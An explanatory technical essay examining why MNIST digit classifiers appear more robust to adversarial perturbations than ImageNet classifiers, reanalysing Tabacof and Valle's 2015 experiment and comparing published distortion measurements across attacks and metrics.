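# Why MNIST classifiers appear more robust to adversarial perturbation than ImageNet classifiers

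## The two kinds of classifier and how a distortion is measured

Neural networks that classify handwritten digits seem harder to fool than those that classify photographs. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) altered images just enough to make a network mislabel them. The changes to the digits were larger and more visible than those to the photographs.

### The images

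The digits come from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image is a 28 by 28 grid of grey values showing one numeral from 0 to 9. Most pixels are close to black or white, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called the images "essentially binary" because each pixel roughly records ink or no ink. They inferred that a classifier ought to cope with a shift of 0.25 in every pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A black pixel shifted that far is still nearer to black than to white, and people can still read the digit.

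The photographs come from the version of ImageNet used in a 2012 recognition contest, which has more than 1.2 million colour training images in 1,000 classes. Some classes are nearly alike. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, give the example of Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, two wolf-like dogs. A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), and each network takes images of one fixed size. OverFeat, the network that Tabacof and Valle attacked, takes 221 by 221 pixels, or 146,523 values. Many others take 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, compared with 784 values for an MNIST image.

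A third collection, CIFAR-10, holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values) in ten classes. Researchers often use it as a small stand-in for ImageNet, mostly because training and attacking many networks on ImageNet takes a lot of computing time. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) names the computing time for large data sets as a limitation of careful measurement. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that one early attack needed more than 50 seconds per image against a CIFAR-10 network on a 2015 laptop. It gives no figure for that attack on ImageNet and says that the attack does not scale to large data sets.

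Using CIFAR-10 in place of ImageNet limits what the comparison with MNIST can show. CIFAR-10 has about four times as many values per image as MNIST, while a typical ImageNet input has 192 times as many. CIFAR-10 also has the same number of classes as MNIST. The comparison is therefore mainly between digits and small photographs, and it leaves the effect of ImageNet's larger inputs and thousand classes largely untested.

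### Attacks and the decision boundary

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered on purpose so that a classifier mislabels it, while a person would still give the original label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term. The distortion, or perturbation, is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original.

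An untargeted attack may produce any wrong label, so on ImageNet it can succeed by changing the label from husky to malamute. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which takes at least as large a distortion and often a much larger one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked an MNIST network with every wrong digit as the target. The average Euclidean length of the distortion was 1.94 for the easiest target and 6.03 for the hardest. Because the choice of target alone changed the distortion by a factor of about three, a targeted figure for one data set and an untargeted figure for another are not comparable.

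It helps to think of an image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label, and the decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. The smallest distortion that changes the label is then the distance from the image to the nearest part of the boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, which labels an image x by the sign of w·x + b, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give this distance exactly:

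distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

The shortest path across the boundary is perpendicular to it. Deep networks have curved boundaries and no simple formula for this distance, so researchers estimate it by attacking the network and measuring the distortion in a successful attack. If an attack succeeds at a distance of 2, the true minimum is 2 or less. A published "minimum distortion" found this way is therefore an upper bound, and a better attack may lower it.

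Three of the attacks that matter here try to make the distortion as short as possible:

- The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues takes its name from a general-purpose optimisation routine. It minimises a weighted sum of the distortion's length and the network's error with respect to a chosen wrong label, and repeats this with different weights to find a short distortion that still produces the label.
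- DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, uses the distance formula to step to the nearest boundary, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. It is untargeted.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack also minimises length plus a weighted penalty. Its penalty is the amount by which the target label's raw score trails the highest other score, and it falls to zero once the target label wins.

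Two others start from a budget, written epsilon or ε, which is the largest distortion the attacker may use. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step,

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the network's error at x),

which moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued from experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies only on the network's gradients.

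The choice of attack can greatly change the measured distortion. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set FGSM's epsilon to the smallest value that fooled a network on 90% of the images, and compared the resulting distortions with DeepFool's. FGSM's distortions were about five times as long on a convolutional MNIST network and more than ten times as long on two ImageNet networks. A weak attack therefore makes both kinds of classifier look more robust than they are, by different factors.

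### Four measures of size

Everything below assumes pixel values between 0 and 1. There are four common ways to put a number on a distortion:

- L0 distance is the number of pixels changed.
- L2 distance is the Euclidean length: square the change in each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root.
- L-infinity distance is the largest change in any single pixel value.
- RMS (root-mean-square) distortion is the typical change per pixel value. The calculation is the same as for L2, except that the sum of squares is divided by the number of pixel values, d, before taking the root.

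It follows that

L2 = RMS × √d.

Suppose that every pixel value changes by 0.01. The RMS distortion and the L-infinity distance are both 0.01 whatever the size of the image. The L2 distance is not:

| Data set | Pixel values (d) | √d | L2 length of a uniform 0.01 change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet at 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 3.9 |

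A perturbation with an L2 length of 1 typically changes each MNIST value by about 0.036, or about nine steps in a 256-level image. On the ImageNet input, a perturbation of the same length typically changes each value by about 0.0026, less than one step.

The choice of measure can change which classifier appears more robust. In what they call an extreme example, Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet network, Inception v3, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody can see. The network takes 299 by 299 colour images, so a change of one step (1/255) in every value would have an L2 length of 2.03. That is slightly more than the 1.94 they needed for the easiest target on MNIST, so by L2 the digit classifier could appear less robust. Per pixel value, however, the MNIST distortion is 0.069 and the ImageNet one is at most 0.004, a difference of about eighteen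 times, which makes the digit classifier appear more robust.

Papers also report different measures of distortion, and their labels can mislead. Carlini and Wagner describe L2 as "root-mean-square" distance, but their formula doesn't divide by the number of values, n. Szegedy and colleagues do divide by n, which is 784 for MNIST. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the L2 length of the distortion by the L2 length of the image. This removes the effect of √d, but a given distortion produces a larger ratio on a dark image than on a bright one, and MNIST images are mostly black.

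Distortion sizes also can't be compared directly when pixel scales differ. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated FGSM with an epsilon of 0.25 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.007 on an ImageNet photograph, but only the MNIST figure is on the 0-to-1 scale. They had rescaled the CIFAR-10 images beforehand, and the 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network's own conversion, or about 0.004 on the 0-to-1 scale.

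### Three meanings of "more robust"

The claim that MNIST classifiers are more robust can mean that fooling them takes a larger minimum distortion, that they have higher accuracy when every attacker has the same fixed distortion budget (robust accuracy), or that people notice the distortions more easily.

If an attack has found a minimum distortion for every test image, the robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images whose minimum distortion exceeds ε. Images that the network already mislabels count as having a minimum distortion of zero. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting robust accuracy against the budget. The area under this curve is the average minimum distortion. For attacks without a budget, the paper recommends reporting the distance rather than the success rate, because such attacks should always succeed eventually. For attacks with a budget,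 *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) runs a binary search for each image to find the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds.

The average minimum distortion and the accuracy at a single budget can still rank two networks differently. For example, one network might have a minimum distortion of 0.1 for half the images and 0.9 for the other half, while another has 0.4 for every image. The first network has the larger average, 0.5 against 0.4, but at a budget of 0.3 its accuracy is 50% and the second network's is 100%. At a budget of 0.5, the first network's accuracy is still 50%, but the second's is 0%.

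Trained networks behave this way too. Risse and colleagues compared several CIFAR-10 networks under L-infinity budgets. One that was adversarially trained, meaning trained on freshly attacked images, was the most accurate at 1/255, with 62%. At 8/255 its accuracy was 8%, the lowest of the four networks trained for robustness, while a network trained with a different robust method went from 57% to 27%. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that all ten of their recent ImageNet defences moved by at least two places in the L-infinity ranking as the budget varied.

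Robust accuracies are also hard to compare between data sets, because the customary budgets differ. Risse and colleagues list L-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 as typical for MNIST and 2/255 to 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and they knew of no published reasons for these values. Scionis and colleagues use reference values of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. An MNIST network tested at 0.3 therefore faces changes about nineteen times as large as an ImageNet network tested at 4/255. If both scored 60%, their robust accuracies would be equal even though the MNIST network had withstood far more distortion per pixel.

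Visibility is harder to measure, because it depends on the viewer, the picture and the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner caution that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. A distortion can also be very visible without fooling the network. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, which made them hardly readable, and a classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial distortions with an RMS of only about 0.06 always fooled the networks they were made for. The direction of a change evidently matters as much as its size, and a viewer can't tell from how conspicuous a change is whether its direction matters to the network.

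Even on MNIST, descriptions of how visible a distortion is vary with whether they refer to the altered image or to the distortion displayed alone. Carlini and Wagner considered almost all of the MNIST images produced by their L2 attacks visually indistinguishable from the original digits. Tabacof and Valle also found their altered images virtually indistinguishable from the originals. Their remark about larger and more visible distortions concerned the differences displayed without the digits.

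## The 2015 experiment that reported the difference

Tabacof and Valle noticed the difference between digits and photographs while testing whether adversarial images are isolated points or form large regions. Some researchers suspected that they were isolated points, which an attacker could reach only by a guided search with full access to the network. Isolated points would be less of a worry in practice than large regions of mislabelled images. Tabacof and Valle made adversarial images for three classifiers, added random noise to them and counted how often the wrong label remained.

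An earlier version of the paper covered only two classifiers, a simple one for MNIST and a deep network for ImageNet. The MNIST distortions were larger and more visible, so Tabacof and Valle suggested that "simple, shallow classifiers" were more robust. For the final version, published at a neural networks conference in 2016, they added a deep network for MNIST. Its distortions were also large, so the first MNIST classifier's shallowness could no longer account for the difference, and they wrote instead that the MNIST classifiers seemed more robust.

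### The attack

Write X for the original image, D for the distortion, c for the correct label and p₁ to pₙ for the probabilities that the classifier gives to the n labels when it sees X + D. The attacker's problem is then to

minimise ‖D‖ subject to L ≤ X + D ≤ U and max(p₁ − p_c, …, pₙ − p_c) > 0.

L and U are the lowest and highest values a pixel can take. The last condition means that at least one wrong label has become more probable than the correct one.

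This problem is awkward even for a linear classifier. The images that a linear classifier labels c form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. The attacker wants the nearest point outside, and the outside of a convex region is not itself convex. A search that only moves downhill can therefore settle on a crossing that isn't the nearest one. An attacker could search separately for each wrong label and keep the shortest result, but Tabacof and Valle judged this too costly for a data set with as many classes as ImageNet. They drew a wrong label a at random instead and solved an easier problem:

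minimise ‖D‖ + C · H(p, pᴬ) subject to L ≤ X + D ≤ U.

The target pᴬ assigns probability 1 to label a and 0 to every other label. H is the cross-entropy, a penalty that is zero when the classifier is certain of label a and grows as the probability of a falls. The constant C sets the weight of this penalty relative to the length of the distortion. Tabacof's (2017) master's dissertation, *Exploring Adversarial Images in Deep Neural Networks*, which includes the experiment, specifies the length term as the squared L2 length. Tabacof also tried the sum of the absolute pixel changes, but it didn't improve the attack.

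If C is too small, the cheapest solution is to leave the image almost alone, and the attack fails. If C is too large, the attack succeeds with a longer distortion than it needs. The algorithm looks for the smallest C that works:

1. Start with a very small C and double it until the minimisation produces an image with label a. This C is the upper limit.
2. Take C = 0 as the lower limit, since with no penalty the best distortion is none at all.
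3. Try the midpoint. If the attack succeeds, keep the new distortion and make the midpoint the upper limit. If it fails, make the midpoint the lower limit.
4. Repeat until the two limits are almost equal, and return the last distortion that worked.

Each trial runs L-BFGS-B, a version of L-BFGS that accepts limits on every variable, which here keep each pixel value between black and white. The routine uses its last 15 steps to estimate how the objective curves, and it stops after at most 150 iterations. During the bisection, each trial starts from the preceding solution to save time.

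Halving the interval in this way finds the smallest workable C only if every larger C also works. A deep network may not meet this condition, and L-BFGS-B can stop at a local optimum. The distortions are therefore upper bounds on the true minimum, as they are for the other attacks.

### The classifiers and the images

The simplest of the three classifiers is logistic regression on MNIST. It computes a weighted sum of the pixel values for each digit and turns the ten sums into probabilities. It mislabels about 7.5% of test digits. The second, which Tabacof and Valle call the ConvNet, is a small convolutional network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 256 units, and it mislabels 0.8%. (Tabacof's dissertation describes a smaller ConvNet, with half as many filters and 200 units, but has the same table of distortions. It is unclear which network produced them.)

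For ImageNet, they used OverFeat with its developers' pretrained weights. OverFeat came fourth in classification at the 2013 ImageNet competition. Its top five predictions did not include the correct label for 14.2% of images.

Tabacof and Valle made 125 adversarial images for each classifier, starting only from images that the classifier had labelled correctly. On MNIST, they drew 125 test digits at random and gave each a random wrong digit as its target. On ImageNet, they drew five classes (abaya, ambulance, banana, kit fox and volcano) and five photographs from each. They attacked each photograph five times, once for each target class (schooner, bolete (a mushroom), hook, lemur and safe), so OverFeat's 125 adversarial images came from only 25 photographs.

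### How large the distortions were

When Tabacof and Valle displayed the distortions alone, they saw no obvious shapes in them, apart from a faint effect on MNIST, as if someone had erased and rewritten part of the digit. They also measured how much the change varied from pixel to pixel within each distortion. The first column below gives their averages over the 125 images, with the spread after the ± sign. The second column is the average divided by 255, which puts it on the 0-to-1 scale, and the third is that result multiplied by √d, which is 28 for MNIST and 382.8 for OverFeat.

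| Classifier | Standard deviation of the distortion (0–255) | The same on a 0–1 scale | L2 length (0–1 scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 18.3 ± 11.3 | 0.072 | 2.0 |
| ConvNet, MNIST | 23.0 ± 9.4 | 0.090 | 2.5 |
| OverFeat, ImageNet | 1.9 ± 2.0 | 0.0075 | 2.9 |

The logistic classifier's distortions were about ten times as large per pixel value as OverFeat's, and the ConvNet's were about twelve times as large. The total lengths of the distortions were much closer, and OverFeat's was the longest.

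The difference in image size accounts for this gap. If all three classifiers had needed distortions of the same L2 length, the change per pixel value would have been √(146,523/784), or about 13.7, times as large on MNIST. Tabacof and Valle measured a slightly smaller gap. Their table therefore supports the claim that MNIST classifiers withstand more distortion per pixel, but not that they withstand more in total.

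The conversion works only if the average pixel change in each distortion is close to zero, because otherwise the standard deviation understates the RMS distortion. The published table seems to contradict this. Its "mean" column, which Tabacof and Valle don't explain, lists 30.7 for logistic regression, 27.5 for the ConvNet and 118.4 for OverFeat. An average change of 118.4 would have brightened the photographs by almost half the full range, yet Tabacof and Valle found the altered photographs virtually indistinguishable from the originals.

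More likely, the column contains an offset from preprocessing. Before classifying an image, Tabacof and Valle subtracted the training set's average pixel value and divided by the standard deviation. They used Torch7, and in *How to do normalization on pretrained imagenet models?*, on a Torch7 forum, Felix (2015) quoted a preprocessing line for OverFeat that subtracts 118.380948 and divides by 61.896913. The earlier version of the table gives OverFeat's mean as 118.38. Reversing both steps to convert a distortion back to the 0–255 scale would add 118.38 to every value, including those that hadn't changed. This would also explain why the OverFeat figure varies by only 0.1 from image to image.

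The match is strong circumstantial evidence of an offset, but it hasn't been confirmed from the code that produced the table. Adding a constant doesn't change a standard deviation, so the published standard deviations would still be correct. The interpretation matters more for MNIST, where both lengths would be about 3.9 if 30.7 and 27.5 were real average changes. Tabacof and Valle preprocessed all the data sets in the same way, so an offset is more likely there too.

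The wide spreads are another reason for caution about the averages. OverFeat's standard deviation is larger than its average distortion. Since distortions can't be negative, a few images with large distortions must have pulled the average up, and a typical photograph probably needed less than 1.9.

Averaging the variance (the square of the standard deviation), which gives large distortions more weight, moves the result in the opposite direction. Tabacof and Valle did this in the earlier version and got 7.6 for OverFeat, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.8 and an L2 length of 4.1. If the ± figures in the later table are standard deviations across images, the same calculation gives lengths of about 2.4 for logistic regression and 2.7 for the ConvNet. The change per pixel value is still eight to nine times as large on MNIST. But the total lengths go from roughly equal to clearly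 longer on ImageNet, so the table isn't enough to determine how the two kinds of classifier compare by L2.

### What random noise did to the labels

For the main experiment, Tabacof and Valle took each adversarial image and its original, added random noise to both and asked the classifier for new labels. They changed each pixel value xᵢ to

x′ᵢ = clamp(xᵢ + e), with e drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance λσ².

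Clamping sets any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. The mean μ and variance σ² are those of the distortion that fooled the classifier on that image. At λ = 1, the noise is therefore about as large as the distortion but has a random direction. They varied λ from 1/32 to 32, so the standard deviation of the noise ranged from 0.18 to 5.7 times that of the distortion. At each level, they drew fresh noise 100 times per image and recorded how many of these probes kept the label.

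Random noise seldom changed the labels of the original images, even when it was as large as the adversarial distortions that had fooled the classifier. The adversarial images were less stable, and the amount of noise they could withstand varied greatly. Still, moving all of them out of the wrong class took noise much stronger than the distortions that had put them there. Tabacof and Valle concluded that many adversarial images lie in fairly dense regions of mislabelled images.

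OverFeat's adversarial images needed the strongest noise relative to their distortions before they lost their adversarial labels, but this noise was weak in absolute terms. OverFeat's average distortion has a standard deviation of 1.9 on the 0–255 scale, so the strongest noise added to its images had a standard deviation of about 11. On MNIST, the noise at λ = 1 already had a standard deviation of about 18 for logistic regression and 23 for the ConvNet. An OverFeat image that kept its adversarial label at λ = 16 had therefore received less noise per pixel than an MNIST image that lost its adversarial label at λ = 1. The experiment measures the size of the mislabelled region relative to its distance from the original image, not which classifier copes better with a given amount of noise.

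Where the attack stops also affects this comparison. The bisection ends when the two limits on C differ by less than a tolerance, which Tabacof and Valle describe only as "a small positive value". An image well inside the wrong region takes more noise to dislodge than one just across the boundary. If the search overshot more on OverFeat than on MNIST, that would explain some of the extra stability. Tabacof and Valle didn't measure how far past the boundary each image lay, but later noise and boundary studies address this question more directly.

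The classifiers also differed in how consistently the 100 probes of one image behaved. With OverFeat at λ = 1, almost every image had either nearly all its probes keep the label or nearly all of them change it. On MNIST, Tabacof describes a much smoother range, with more images whose probes were split. This contrast is less secure than the others, because in the earlier version of the paper he and Valle described the curves for logistic regression on MNIST as falling sharply too. The average variance of the logistic classifier's distortions also rose between the versions, from about 270 to roughly 460 by the calculation above, while OverFeat's stayed the same. They had evidently repeated the logistic experiment, and the smoother curves may depend on details of the new run.

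Finally, Tabacof and Valle changed the type of noise. Adversarial distortions have heavier tails than normal noise, so extreme pixel changes are more common. Excess kurtosis, a standard measure of this, is zero for a normal distribution, but for the distortions it averaged 7.8 with logistic regression, 17.6 with the ConvNet and 6.5 with OverFeat. To imitate these tails, they drew noise values at random from the pixel changes in the distortion. The new noise kept the distortion's variance and extremes but not its spatial pattern.

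OverFeat's labels changed more often under this noise than under normal noise of equal variance, for both adversarial and original images. The MNIST classifiers reacted similarly to the two types. This is expected for logistic regression, because each of its scores is a weighted sum over hundreds of pixels, and many small random contributions add up to nearly the same distribution whatever their individual tails, provided their variance is the same. OverFeat's reaction is harder to explain. Heavy tails can't be the whole reason, since the ConvNet's distortions had the heaviest tails and the ConvNet hardly reacted. Tabacof and Valle suggested studying the spatial pattern of the distortions next, because neither type of noise preserved it.

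Tabacof and Valle observed that clamping had little effect on the statistics of the noise, which is surprising for MNIST because most pixels in a digit image are black and clamping cancels any noise that would make a black pixel darker. At the higher noise levels, clamping should have removed a good deal of the noise from the digits and much less from the photographs, so a given λ may not have produced quite the same amount of noise in both.

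### Logistic regression against the ConvNet

The two MNIST classifiers are the only pair in the experiment that share a data set, so differences between them can't come from the images. Fooling the ConvNet took somewhat larger distortions than fooling the logistic classifier (23.0 against 18.3), although the spreads overlap heavily. More of the logistic classifier's adversarial images than the ConvNet's went back to the correct label under weak noise, but more of them also kept the wrong label under strong noise.

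Tabacof and Valle wrote in their abstract that, for the same task, the shallow classifier "seems more robust" than the deep one, but in their conclusion they wrote only that it "seems no more susceptible". Tabacof's dissertation contains both statements. The weaker one fits the results better. The distortion sizes favour the ConvNet if anything, and the only result in favour of logistic regression is that its adversarial images reverted to their original classification more easily under weak noise. This is inconvenient for an attacker, but it doesn't mean that the classifier was hard to fool in the first place.

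Tabacof and Valle included logistic regression partly to extend the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues to a shallow classifier. In their conclusion, they also contrasted the result with the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too linearly. If so, logistic regression should have been easier to fool, since it is the more linear of the two classifiers. Tabacof and Valle inferred that the phenomenon "may be more complex".

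### What the comparison with ImageNet leaves open

The ConvNet's results make it unlikely that the digit classifiers seemed robust merely because one of them was shallow. The experiment can't separate the other possible explanations, because OverFeat differs from the digit classifiers in several ways at once. Its inputs are in colour and have 187 times as many values as an MNIST image, it chooses among 1,000 classes instead of ten, it learned from a much larger training set, and its architecture differs from the ConvNet's. OverFeat is also the only ImageNet network in the study, so some of the apparent difference between data sets may be peculiar to OverFeat.

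Tabacof and Valle claimed little beyond the difference itself. They wrote that a strong, deep model on a complex task "seems to be more susceptible". They asked whether powerful classifiers inevitably have this weakness, and answered that "we still know too little".

The choice of targets may have hidden part of the gap. Turning a kit fox into a safe or a schooner is a large change for a classifier with hundreds of animal labels, and an untargeted attack would probably have needed less distortion. MNIST has only nine wrong labels for each image, so a random one is more likely to be among the nearest. Tabacof and Valle treated the target as another source of random variation and considered it harmless to their analysis. That is reasonable for testing whether adversarial images are isolated, but less so for comparing distortion sizes.

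Another weakness is that the 125 attacks on OverFeat used only 25 photographs, all from five of the 1,000 classes. Five attacks on the same photograph with different targets are likely to give related results, so the 125 attacks provide less information than attacks on 125 separate images would.

The same limit of 150 iterations may also have affected the two data sets differently, because L-BFGS-B had to adjust 146,523 values for OverFeat and only 784 for MNIST. If it stopped before it had finished shortening the OverFeat distortions, the true minimum for OverFeat is lower than the published figures. In that case, the gap per pixel is wider than tenfold, and the total lengths may not be similar.

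## Measurements of the smallest distortion that fools each network

Tabacof and Valle compared two digit classifiers with a single ImageNet network. Between 2013 and 2018, four other groups also attacked MNIST and ImageNet networks with the same method, and all four found that the MNIST networks withstood more distortion per pixel. The figures below come from networks without defences, and the ImageNet designs date from 2012 to 2017. The 2026 comparison by Scionis and colleagues can't update them because it covers defended ImageNet networks.

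### The figures

Szegedy and colleagues made the earliest measurements. They attacked six MNIST classifiers with L-BFGS, and reducing accuracy on the training images to zero took an average RMS distortion of 0.058 to 0.14. They also made AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, label 64 photographs as ostriches, with an average distortion of 0.006508. They don't repeat the formula beside this number, but if it is also an RMS distortion, the MNIST distortions were 9 to 22 times as large per pixel value.

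Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked two networks for each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner attacked one network per data set, using separate attacks for L0, L2 and L-infinity. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked two undefended networks for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. They used the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and iterative FGSM, which takes many small FGSM steps.

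The last column below is the MNIST figure divided by the ImageNet figure. A value above 1 means the MNIST networks withstood more distortion.

| Study | Measure | Attack and target | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Szegedy and colleagues | RMS | L-BFGS, targeted | 0.058–0.14 | – | 0.0065 | 9–22 |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | L2 ÷ image length | DeepFool, untargeted | 0.11–0.20 | 0.023–0.030 | 0.0019–0.0027 | 41–105 |
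| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | L2 ÷ image length | FGSM, untargeted | 0.39–1.0 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.035–0.047 | 8–29 |
| Carlini and Wagner | L2 | Own attack, easiest target | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Carlini and Wagner | L2 | Own attack, random target | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| Carlini and Wagner | L2 | Own attack, hardest target | 2.60 | 0.51 | 2.22 | 1.2 |
| Carlini and Wagner | L-infinity | Own attack, easiest target | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 | 33 |
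| Carlini and Wagner | L-infinity | Own attack, random target | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 27 |
| Carlini and Wagner | L-infinity | Own attack, hardest target | 0.23 | 0.019 | 0.01 | 23 |
| Carlini and Wagner | L0 (pixels) | Own attack, easiest target | 8.5 | 5.9 | 48 | 0.18 |
| Carlini and Wagner | L0 (pixels) | Own attack, random target | 16 | 13 | 410 | 0.04 |
| Carlini and Wagner | L0 (pixels) | Own attack, hardest target | 33 | 24 | 5,200 | 0.006 |
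| Weng and colleagues | L2 | Carlini-Wagner, random target | 1.83–2.01 | 0.37–0.67 | 0.60–0.65 | 2.8–3.4 |
| Weng and colleagues | L-infinity | Iterative FGSM, random target | 0.17–0.26 | 0.023–0.024 | 0.010–0.012 | 14–26 |

Carlini and Wagner's "easiest" and "hardest" rows are only roughly comparable across data sets. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they tried all nine wrong labels for each image. On ImageNet, they ran an untargeted attack and an attack aimed at the label that the network considered least likely. Their L2 figures for MNIST are lower than the 1.94 and 6.03 given earlier, which come from their comparison of attack designs. The finished attack restarts from several random points near the image, which may be why it found smaller distortions.

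The table leaves out the budgets that Goodfellow and colleagues used, 0.25 on MNIST and about 0.004 on ImageNet, because they didn't search for the smallest that worked. At 0.25, FGSM fooled a shallow MNIST classifier on 99.9% of the test digits, so a smaller budget would have been enough for many of them. Still, both budgets are close to the averages Carlini and Wagner found when they searched for the smallest FGSM budget for each image, which were 0.22 on MNIST for the easiest target and 0.004 on ImageNet for an untargeted attack.

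### How the gap changes with the measure

In Carlini and Wagner's random-target results, the MNIST network withstood 27 times as much distortion as the ImageNet network by L-infinity, but only 1.8 times as much by L2. The ratios differ because the ImageNet network, Inception v3, takes far more values per image (268,203) than the MNIST network. Dividing each L2 length by √d, where d is the number of values per image, gives an RMS distortion of 0.063 on MNIST and 0.0019 on ImageNet, a ratio of 34.

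By L-infinity, the MNIST changes are large even in ordinary image units. The easiest target took 0.13, or 33 of the 255 steps between black and white. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack needed about one step on average, but a random target took one and a half and the least likely label took two and a half. One step must therefore have been too little for many combinations of image and target. These averages only partly support their statement that changing the lowest bit of each value, a change of one step, could give an image "any desired label".

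L0 reverses the comparison, because the attacker has to change more pixels on ImageNet than on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner considered this misleading. They remarked that the ImageNet attack changes about ten times as many pixels, but that the images have 114 times as many, so the fraction of pixels changed is much smaller. Their remark fits their table only loosely:

| Target | Pixels changed, ImageNet ÷ MNIST | Share of MNIST pixels | Share of ImageNet pixels |
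| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easiest | 5.6 | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| Random | 26 | 2.0% | 0.46% |
| Hardest | 158 | 4.2% | 5.8% |

The MNIST network withstands changes to a larger share of the image than the ImageNet network when the target is easy or random, but a smaller share when the target is the hardest one. The L0 measurements therefore don't support a general claim that MNIST classifiers are more robust, even when corrected for image size.

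The widest gap in the main table, 41 to 105 times, comes from dividing each distortion by the norm of the image, which makes networks look more robust on dark images such as digits. Darkness can't account for most of the gap, because even if the RMS pixel value of a typical photograph were twice that of a typical digit, correcting for this would still leave a gap of about 20 to 50 times.

### How the gap changes with the target and the attack

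The choice of target affects the distortion needed much more on ImageNet than on MNIST. From the easiest target to the hardest, Carlini and Wagner's L2 distortion roughly doubled on MNIST but grew sevenfold on ImageNet. This is plausible because ImageNet has 999 wrong labels for each image, and some are likely to be very close to the original image and others very far away. It also suggests that Tabacof and Valle's random targets hid part of the gap between the two datasets.

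The hardest-target ratio of 1.2 is doubtful, however. Weng and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on Inception v3 with the least likely label as the target, and their average L2 distortion was 0.63, compared with Carlini and Wagner's 2.22. Their MNIST results nearly agreed, at 2.4 to 2.6 for Weng and colleagues and 2.60 for Carlini and Wagner. The two studies used different photographs, 100 in one and up to 1,000 in the other, but sampling alone is unlikely to produce a factor of 3.5. If 2.22 is a loose upper bound on the smallest distortion, the L2 gap for the hardest targets is closer to the 2.8 to 4.1 times found from Weng and colleagues' figures.

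The gap tends to look smaller under weak attacks. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' results, replacing DeepFool with FGSM reduces the ratio from 41–105 to 8–29. Of the two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet (a version of AlexNet) withstood more distortion than GoogLeNet under DeepFool but less under FGSM.

Success rates from a weak attack can make an ImageNet network look harder to fool than an MNIST network. When Carlini and Wagner ran FGSM with random targets, it succeeded on 42% of MNIST images and only 2% of ImageNet images. They noted that earlier attacks did worse as the task became harder, while their own did better.

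The RMS figures from different years fit this pattern. Fooling Szegedy and colleagues' two multilayer MNIST networks took an RMS distortion of 0.058 and 0.065 in 2013, and the later Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST give 0.063 to 0.072. On ImageNet, the figure falls from 0.0065 for AlexNet to between 0.001 and 0.002 for the later networks. Nearly all of the growth in the gap per pixel value therefore comes from lower ImageNet figures. Possible reasons include better attacks and changes in the networks.

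Weng and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for 2,000 iterations on MNIST and 1,000 on the other data sets, because earlier work had found MNIST more difficult to attack. They cite *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017), which extended the attack to favour distortions that change fewer pixels and called MNIST "the most difficult dataset" of the three. The extra iterations can't have created the gap. A longer search normally finds a smaller distortion, so if anything they made the MNIST networks look less robust. The ImageNet distortions might also have shrunk with another 1,000 iterations.

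Their L-infinity comparison also makes the gap look smaller, for a different reason. They chose the iterative FGSM budget for each image from a fixed list whose smallest entry was 0.01, and the ImageNet averages of 0.010 to 0.012 are close to this limit. Another of their results suggests that smaller distortions were possible. With the runner-up label as the target, iterative FGSM needed an L-infinity distortion of 0.010 against MobileNet, while the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, which isn't designed to minimise L-infinity, needed only 0.006. The true L-infinity ratio is therefore probably above the 14 to 26 in the table.

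### Accuracy and architecture

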